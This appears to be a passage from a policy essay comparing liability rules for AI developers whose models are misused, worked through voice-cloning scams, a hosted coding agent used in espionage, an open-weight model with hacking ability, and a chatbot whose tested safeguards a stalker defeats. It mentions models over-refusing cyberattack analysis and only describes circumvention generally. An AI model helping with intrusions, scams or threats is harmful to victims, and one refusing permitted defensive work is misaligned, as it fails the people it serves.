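In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball explains why developers should want this kind of compromise. Software companies have long avoided most liability by disclaiming it in their contracts, but courts can extend tort law to AI without new legislation, much as they built modern product liability. He compares today's lawsuits to a casino where a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums. He also sketches a more radical alternative, in which AI systems would negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers.

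The most important objection, made in a reader's comment under the essay, is that if a careless developer is immune, a bystander with no contract bears a loss that she could not have prevented and the developer could have. The commenter considers this unfair, and also inefficient because the developer is better placed to spend money on safety. In the commenter's view, high legal costs don't justify immunity, since they usually hurt the victim more than the company, and legislators could reduce them directly.

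This objection is weaker against certification, because a certified developer has had to convince a certifier that it takes care. But a certificate shows only what the certifier checked. Suppose a certifier approves a chatbot's filters in January. In March the developer loosens them because customers complain about refusals, and in April a stalker uses the chatbot to write threats. Under negligence law, the victim could try to prove that the March change was careless. Under Ball's exchange, she could lose no matter how careless the change was, unless the statute withdrew the developer's protection.

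A legislature could protect only developers that were still following the certified practices when the misuse occurred. That would be fairer to the victim, but the court would have to examine the developer's conduct again, and much of the saving in legal costs would disappear.

Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose securities they rated were also their customers. Ball proposes safeguards to keep certifiers from competing by lowering their standards. These safeguards would depend on the government noticing lax certification before people were hurt, which would require some of the expertise that Ball doubts a government regulator would have.

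### Strict but limited liability for catastrophes

Ball accepts that liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes. He writes that managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, and suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may eventually help. Cristian Trout based a 2024 proposal on the nuclear precedent. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and require them to carry insurance.

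American nuclear operators work under a similar arrangement. Each buys private insurance, all of them share the cost of a loss that exceeds it, and federal law limits their total liability to roughly $16 billion. Victims of a serious accident generally don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Under strict liability, victims of a disaster would not have to reconstruct decisions made inside a company that only partly understands its own model. But liability accomplishes little if the developer can't pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses this as the problem of the "judgment-proof" company, whose possible liabilities exceed its assets.

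In an invented example, a developer has $5 billion and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the total expected loss by $50 million a year but the developer's by only $2.5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

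Suppose the law makes the developer liable for up to $50 billion and requires it to insure the full amount. The insurer expects to pay out $50 million a year. If the safeguard halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $25 million, so the developer gains by spending $20 million on the safeguard. If liability is limited to $20 billion, the premium can fall by only $10 million, and the developer is better off without the safeguard. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but a low limit gives the developer much less reason to be careful.

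Insurance can also increase harm, because a company that no longer bears a loss may take less care to avoid it (moral hazard). An insurer can respond by inspecting the developer, charging more for risky conduct, leaving part of each loss with the developer, or refusing cover. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall.

Trout finds this most likely for catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders. Customers already punish a company whose product hurts them, but outsiders cannot. AI developers also race for customers, their founders tend to be overconfident, and their rivals benefit from safety research without paying for it. An insurer with a large sum at stake could push against all these tendencies.

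The market is unlikely to produce that insurer on its own, so Trout favors a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes but not everyday losses. Ideally, a few large developers would jointly own one specialized insurer. The law would also bar a developer from insuring only with its own subsidiary, because the money would then stay within the group. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

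Under strict liability, a usage policy would not excuse the developer, but an insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that enforced its policy by testing its safeguards and promptly closing offenders' accounts. Someone would then examine the enforcement record every year, instead of once in a lawsuit after a disaster.

Pricing is the main difficulty. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and if an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a reckless one, it will charge both the same. Trout discusses insurers that have priced catastrophic risks, including nuclear accidents and terrorism. But critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or that encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality and hide information. A jointly owned insurer would have less reason to undercut competitors,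 though its owners might still agree to be lenient with one another.

Deliberate misuse makes insurance harder to price, because an attacker can look for whatever the insurer failed to check. A legislature would also have to decide whether a terrorist's use of a model counts as an accident. If it doesn't, strict liability would not cover the forbidden uses that worry people most. Counting it as an accident could leave a careful developer owing billions for an attack that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped, and the developer might decide not to release a useful model. Either way, the rule would not help a woman depicted in a fake nude, because her loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe.

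## Comparing four liability rules on four cases

Statutes and bills differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a result depends on the way they treat a written prohibition. Four simplified rules isolate that question:

- Under a formal shield, a clear prohibition protects the developer.
- Under a knowledge rule, the prohibition protects the developer unless it knew of the particular misuse or encouraged it. Willful blindness counts as knowledge.
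- Under an implementation rule, the prohibition protects the developer only if it took reasonable steps to make the prohibition effective, given the danger and the control it had over the model.
- Under strict liability, the prohibition never protects the developer, which pays for harm from misuse however careful it was.

Protection here means a complete defense against a claim by a stranger whom the misuse injured. A developer that loses this defense under one of the first three rules can still win the lawsuit, because the victim must also prove an ordinary claim such as negligence. Under strict liability, she must prove only that someone misused the model and that the misuse caused her harm.

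In each of the four cases below, the developer's policy or license clearly forbids what the user did. We also assume that the law compensates the kind of loss the victim suffered.

### A voice-cloning service with a consent box

A scammer finds a video of a young man and uploads the audio to a voice-cloning service. He ticks a box stating that he has the speaker's consent, then uses the cloned voice to beg the man's grandmother for bail money. She sends $15,000. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, says some families have reportedly lost that much to such calls.

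In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a study of six companies' voice-cloning tools, in which investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), four of the companies (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) required only a ticked box or similar declaration. Resemble AI required a live recording, and Descript required a spoken statement of consent. NBC Miami reports that the investigators got past Resemble's check easily, while Descript's was somewhat effective. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies failed to take basic steps, and that products with minimal safeguards may violate consumer protection law.

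The study shows what each product let a tester do, but not how many scams each company's customers carried out. A company with a weak consent check may also have other safeguards. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* notes that ElevenLabs was one of the few services that charged to create a voice, and that it had partnered with Reality Defender, which detects deepfakes. A court would have to consider those measures before deciding that ElevenLabs relied on a checkbox alone. The service in this example has no safeguard besides the checkbox.

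Under the formal shield, the service wins because its terms forbid cloning a voice without consent. It also wins under the knowledge rule, unless someone had reported this scammer or the company had advertised its product for impersonating people. The 2025 study gave companies notice that people could misuse their tools, but it did not identify any particular scammer.

Under the implementation rule, the service loses its protection because the company relied entirely on the user's word. A consent box mostly repeats the prohibition, and a man who is about to steal $15,000 will also lie about consent. Descript's check is evidence that a better safeguard was feasible.

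The company's position gets worse over time. In July 2026, sixteen months after the study, Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleged that Speechify still relied on a checkbox and an easily evaded script-reading step. Law students at UCLA prepared the document for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. The testers say they entered wording from known scams, including a frightened grandchild's plea for bail, and Speechify's voices read all of it. Speechify offered voice cloning from $19 a month. These allegations are untested, but a company in that position could not plausibly say in 2026 that nobody had pointed out the problem.

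Strict liability would make the service pay even if it had used the best consent check available. But under any of the four rules, the grandmother would still have to prove which company's tool made the voice, and a phone call leaves little evidence of that.

### A hosted coding agent used for intrusion

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its AI system, Claude, to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organizations.

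If attackers use a similar coding agent to steal a hospital's patient records and the hospital sues the developer, the formal shield protects the developer. The knowledge rule does too, if the theft happened before anyone at the company noticed the attackers.

The developer would lose its protection under the knowledge rule if it identified the attackers' account on Monday and left it open to see what they would do next, and they stole the records on Thursday, because it knew about the misuse. It might have had a good reason to wait, since closing one account could have warned the group to move to others before the developer had found them. A court could weigh that reason under the implementation rule, but not under a strict reading of the knowledge rule.

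Under the implementation rule, the developer probably keeps its protection if its monitoring was reasonably sensitive and its response reasonably quick. Prompt suspension is good evidence that the developer acted reasonably to prevent harm after the first warning. For an earlier theft, the court would have to decide whether a reasonable monitoring system would have raised the alarm sooner, or whether the model should have refused the work.

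Published reports of disrupted attacks cannot fully answer that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks to fraud, and says the company stopped the activity in each one. In one case, a Russia-linked group targeted more than 20 government, diplomatic, intelligence and defense organizations. But as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, the report does not give broader figures on the scale of misuse that Anthropic is detecting. Like xAI's count of suspended accounts, a list of stopped attacks leaves out the attackers the company missed, so the hospital's lawyers would want an audit of the monitoring system.

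Strict liability makes the developer pay for every successful intrusion its agent helped cause, including those that no reasonable monitoring would have caught in time. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to pay anything, so the developer could have to pay for all the damage.

### An open-weight model whose license bans cyberattacks

A criminal downloads an open-weight model, runs it on his own computers and uses it to break into a factory's network. The model's license forbids cyberattacks, and the developer never learns who the criminal is.

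Both the formal shield and the knowledge rule protect this developer. It cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so it will almost never know about a particular attack, though tests may warn it about the general danger. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and that it completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts. The best closed models were much more capable, averaging 76.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws compared with Kimi K3's 32%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

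The institutes first published these results on 23 July, when Moonshot was already offering Kimi K3 as a hosted service and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Such results would not matter under the knowledge rule, because they do not identify any attacker, but they could decide the case under the implementation rule, because a developer that receives them before release can still change the model or postpone its release.

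Moonshot made such a change to its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the exercises used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It kept the model's general coding skills, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

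The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the new model's gain would have been 57.2 percentage points without the cuts, which removed only about a sixth of it. These results show that an open-weight developer can reduce a danger before release, but not that Moonshot reduced it enough.

Moonshot did not aim to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, slightly higher than K3.1 Pro, so a criminal could have downloaded that model instead. This would help Moonshot argue that its release did not cause a particular attack. The argument is weaker if every open-weight developer can make it by pointing to the others' models.

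This work would not count under the formal shield. The license on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lists no forbidden uses and requires only that people comply with the law. If K3.1 Pro came with the same license, Moonshot might not qualify for the shield, while a developer that had filtered nothing could qualify by adding one sentence forbidding cyberattacks.

Strict liability is hardest on this developer. The developer could owe damages years later for an attack that used a copy someone else had retrained to be better at hacking, and it could not withdraw the model. Ball argues that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for open weights, because a developer can always protect a closed model better. That follows only if courts compare an open release with a closed one. They could instead compare the developer's precautions with those a careful open-weight developer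 would have taken, such as testing for attacks and filtering the training data. Ball's objection remains strong for an extremely dangerous model, because reasonable care might then mean not releasing the weights.

### A chatbot whose tested safeguards fail

In the last case, a stalker gets a chatbot to write threats to his former partner after three weeks of trying. The developer had hired outside testers before release, fixed the problems they found and repeated the tests after each update. Nobody had reported the weakness the stalker used.

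The user deserves most of the blame, and only strict liability makes the developer pay damages. Under the implementation rule, the developer keeps its protection because its safeguards were reasonable, even though they failed. One failure is weak evidence of carelessness. Klyman cites a series of studies in which researchers defeated developers' safeguards, and concludes that even companies with closed models probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases.

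Two facts could change this result. If the testers had found the same weakness in February and the developer had not fixed it by the time the stalker used it in June, the testing would count against the developer. The developer would also have to explain why three weeks of refused requests from one account did not lead to a review, just as OpenAI may have to explain the 1,800 refusals it says ChatGPT gave the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

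### Where the rules disagree

| Case | Formal shield | Knowledge rule | Implementation rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning service with only a consent box | Protected | Protected, unless it knew about this scammer or encouraged impersonation | Not protected | Liable |
| Coding agent with monitoring and prompt suspensions | Protected | Protected, unless it left a known attacker's account open | Probably protected | Liable |
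| Open-weight model with a ban on cyberattacks | Protected | Protected, unless it encouraged attacks | Depends on its tests and precautions before release | Liable |
| Chatbot with well-tested safeguards | Protected | Protected, unless it knew about this user | Probably protected | Liable |

The formal shield and strict liability each give the same answer in all four cases, so a court can apply them without studying the developer's conduct. But each rule also treats the consent box and the well-tested chatbot the same way.

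The knowledge rule and the implementation rule differ most on the voice service and the coding agent. Under the knowledge rule, the voice service is fairly safe from liability because it never looks for scammers, and the coding agent's developer is at greater risk because it found the attackers. The implementation rule reverses this, which reduces the incentive to avoid monitoring.

The choice between the implementation rule and strict liability depends mostly on who should bear the losses that reasonable care would not prevent. In an invented example, scammers use a voice service to steal $3 million a year, and a spoken consent check would cost the company $400,000 a year and stop half the thefts. Under the formal shield or the knowledge rule, the company normally pays none of the $3 million, so it has no financial reason to add the check.

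Under the implementation rule, the company can spend $400,000 or risk paying $3 million, so it adds the check. It also adds the check under strict liability, because doing so cuts its total cost from $3 million to $1.9 million. The rules differ over the remaining $1.5 million in thefts, which the victims bear under the implementation rule and the company bears under strict liability. Strict liability gives the company a reason to keep looking for a better check after it has met the usual standard.

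That comparison assumes that every victim sues and wins. If only one in five does, strict liability costs the company $600,000 without the check and $700,000 with it ($300,000 in damages plus $400,000 for the check), so the company leaves the check out. Under the implementation rule, the company adds the check, because spending $400,000 on it ends the company's liability altogether and avoids $600,000 in damages. If only one in ten victims sues and wins, the check costs the company more than it saves under either rule, so a regulator would have to require it.

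### What enforcement costs

The implementation rule has its own drawbacks, because developers have to do the enforcing. Klyman warns that enforcement often means watching users' interactions closely, and that weak data protection could then expose what users wrote. How serious this is depends on the product. A consent check for voices does not involve reading conversations, and filtering training data does not involve users at all. Detecting an intrusion does require the developer to watch what its customers do, and a coding agent's customers may be working on confidential software. The privacy objection is probably strongest for a general chatbot, because people confide in it so much.

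Strict enforcement can also block lawful work. Klyman notes that rules about illegal drugs can obstruct services that try to keep drug users safe. Rules about sexual content can keep sex workers from using a chatbot to answer clients, even though it might spare them some harassment. A robotics company could break the Llama 2 rule on operating "heavy machinery" by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Safety researchers may lose their accounts for testing whether a model follows its developer's policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates have signed an open letter against such disproportionate enforcement.

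Cybersecurity has the same difficulty, because people who defend software need to understand attacks. Technology companies have reported that closed American models refused to analyze certain cyberattacks, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's Kimi K3 fuels fears safety curbs are holding back US AI*. Moonshot says open-weight models help more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected older systems. If that is right, removing hacking material makes a model less useful to some defenders as well as to attackers. A court should count those lost uses as part of the burden of the precaution.

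Small developers would pay more per user. A review team that costs $600,000 a year comes to less than one cent per user for a service with 100 million users, but $6 per user for one with 100,000. Companies that host other developers' models would also have to enforce several policies at once. Klyman found that, among developers on Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic's policy agreed with those of six others on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories of forbidden use.

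A court could expect fewer staff and less elaborate monitoring from a small company. It should not excuse a small company from a cheap and obvious check, because a scammer can do as much harm with a start-up's voice clone as with a large company's. The court should also consider only whether the company enforced the clause that would have protected the victim. A voice service's failure to enforce its rules on spam is irrelevant to a claim over a fake kidnapping call.

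It is harder to keep liability from discouraging open release. If developers fear lawsuits over downloaded copies, some will keep their weights private, and hospitals or universities that want to run a model on their own machines will have fewer to choose from. Strict liability would discourage open release the most. The implementation rule would discourage it less if developers knew in advance which tests and filters courts expected, but they would not know this at first.

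### Victims' losses and the case for a shield

On the other side are the victims of the misuse. The Consumer Federation of America cites FTC figures showing that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The FBI puts the average reported scam loss among people aged 60 and over at more than $38,000. Neither figure separates scams that used AI voices from the rest, so we can't tell from them how much harm voice cloning has caused, but they do show that a single successful call can cost a victim far more than a year's subscription to a cloning tool.

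A formal shield would do little for these victims. Klyman notes that a company can publish a policy as a kind of public relations statement, which costs nothing if the company does not invest in enforcement. An unenforced policy still has some value, because most users don't want to break it and companies with cautious lawyers usually comply. But the policy needs to stop the scammer in the first case, who is neither an ordinary user nor a cautious company.

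Ball offers the best argument for a broad shield. Someone who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity company to pay for crimes people commit with its electricity. He argues that AI will similarly underlie almost everything people do, and that its developers cannot pay for all the resulting misuse.

This argument is stronger for a general-purpose model than for a voice-cloning service, which creates the false voice rather than transmitting it. Ball also acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. A formal shield without similar regulation would give AI companies the protection those industries have without the duties that accompany it.

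Consumer Reports prefers a comparison with data security. In comments to the FTC on impersonation, it said the agency had required companies for nineteen years to protect consumers' data from malicious outsiders. If a hacker steals a shop's customer records, the shop can't defend its poor security by pointing out that hacking is illegal. By the same reasoning, a voice service should have to do more than point out that its terms forbid fraud.

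Still, arguing about what was reasonable is expensive. Ball reports that only about half of the money from American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation program for vaccine injuries. The implementation rule would need more evidence than the other three, so lawyers and expert witnesses would probably take a large share of the money. Rules about who has to prove what could reduce that cost.

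### Which facts should shift the burden of proof

The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A victim who had to prove that a developer's safeguards were unreasonable would often lose, because the developer has the logs and test results. But if developers had to prove that their safeguards were reasonable whenever anyone was hurt, the implementation rule could come close to strict liability for small companies that keep few records.

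A sensible compromise is for the victim to prove that the developer's model produced or assisted the forbidden act, and then one further fact that makes the enforcement look inadequate. The developer would then have to prove that it had reasonably implemented its prohibition. Any of these facts should be enough:

1. The developer relied only on the user's promise, although competitors were using a stronger check.
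2. The model fulfilled a request that openly stated a forbidden purpose, and repeated tests produce the same result.
3. The developer had received a specific warning about the account or the weakness and had not acted on it within a reasonable time.
4. The developer refuses to produce relevant records, or stopped keeping them after complaints began.

The first fact would shift the burden to the voice service. None of these facts is present in the chatbot case, so the stalker's victim would have to show what the developer should have done differently. In the coding agent case, who bears the burden would depend on whether the developer had received an earlier warning and whether it hands over its logs. If it does hand them over, the hospital's experts can check when the first sign of the attack appeared.

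The injury alone should not shift the burden, because some misuse will get past even good safeguards. The decision to release weights openly should not shift it either. An open-weight developer should have to produce the tests it ran before release and explain what it did about the results, but it can't reasonably be required to prove what happened on a stranger's computer. Failing to test for a danger named in its own license could reasonably shift the burden too.

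Good evidence should also be able to shift the burden of proof to the victim. As an alternative to full protection, Ball suggests that a certified developer could receive a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The victim would then lose unless she proved that the developer had been careless. This presumption is easier to justify if the certifier tested the safeguard that later failed.

For small companies, a court could shift only the duty to produce evidence and leave the burden of persuasion with the victim. The voice service would have to hand over the account's history, earlier complaints and any tests of its consent check. If it had never tested the check, it would have to say so, and the grandmother could use that admission in her case.
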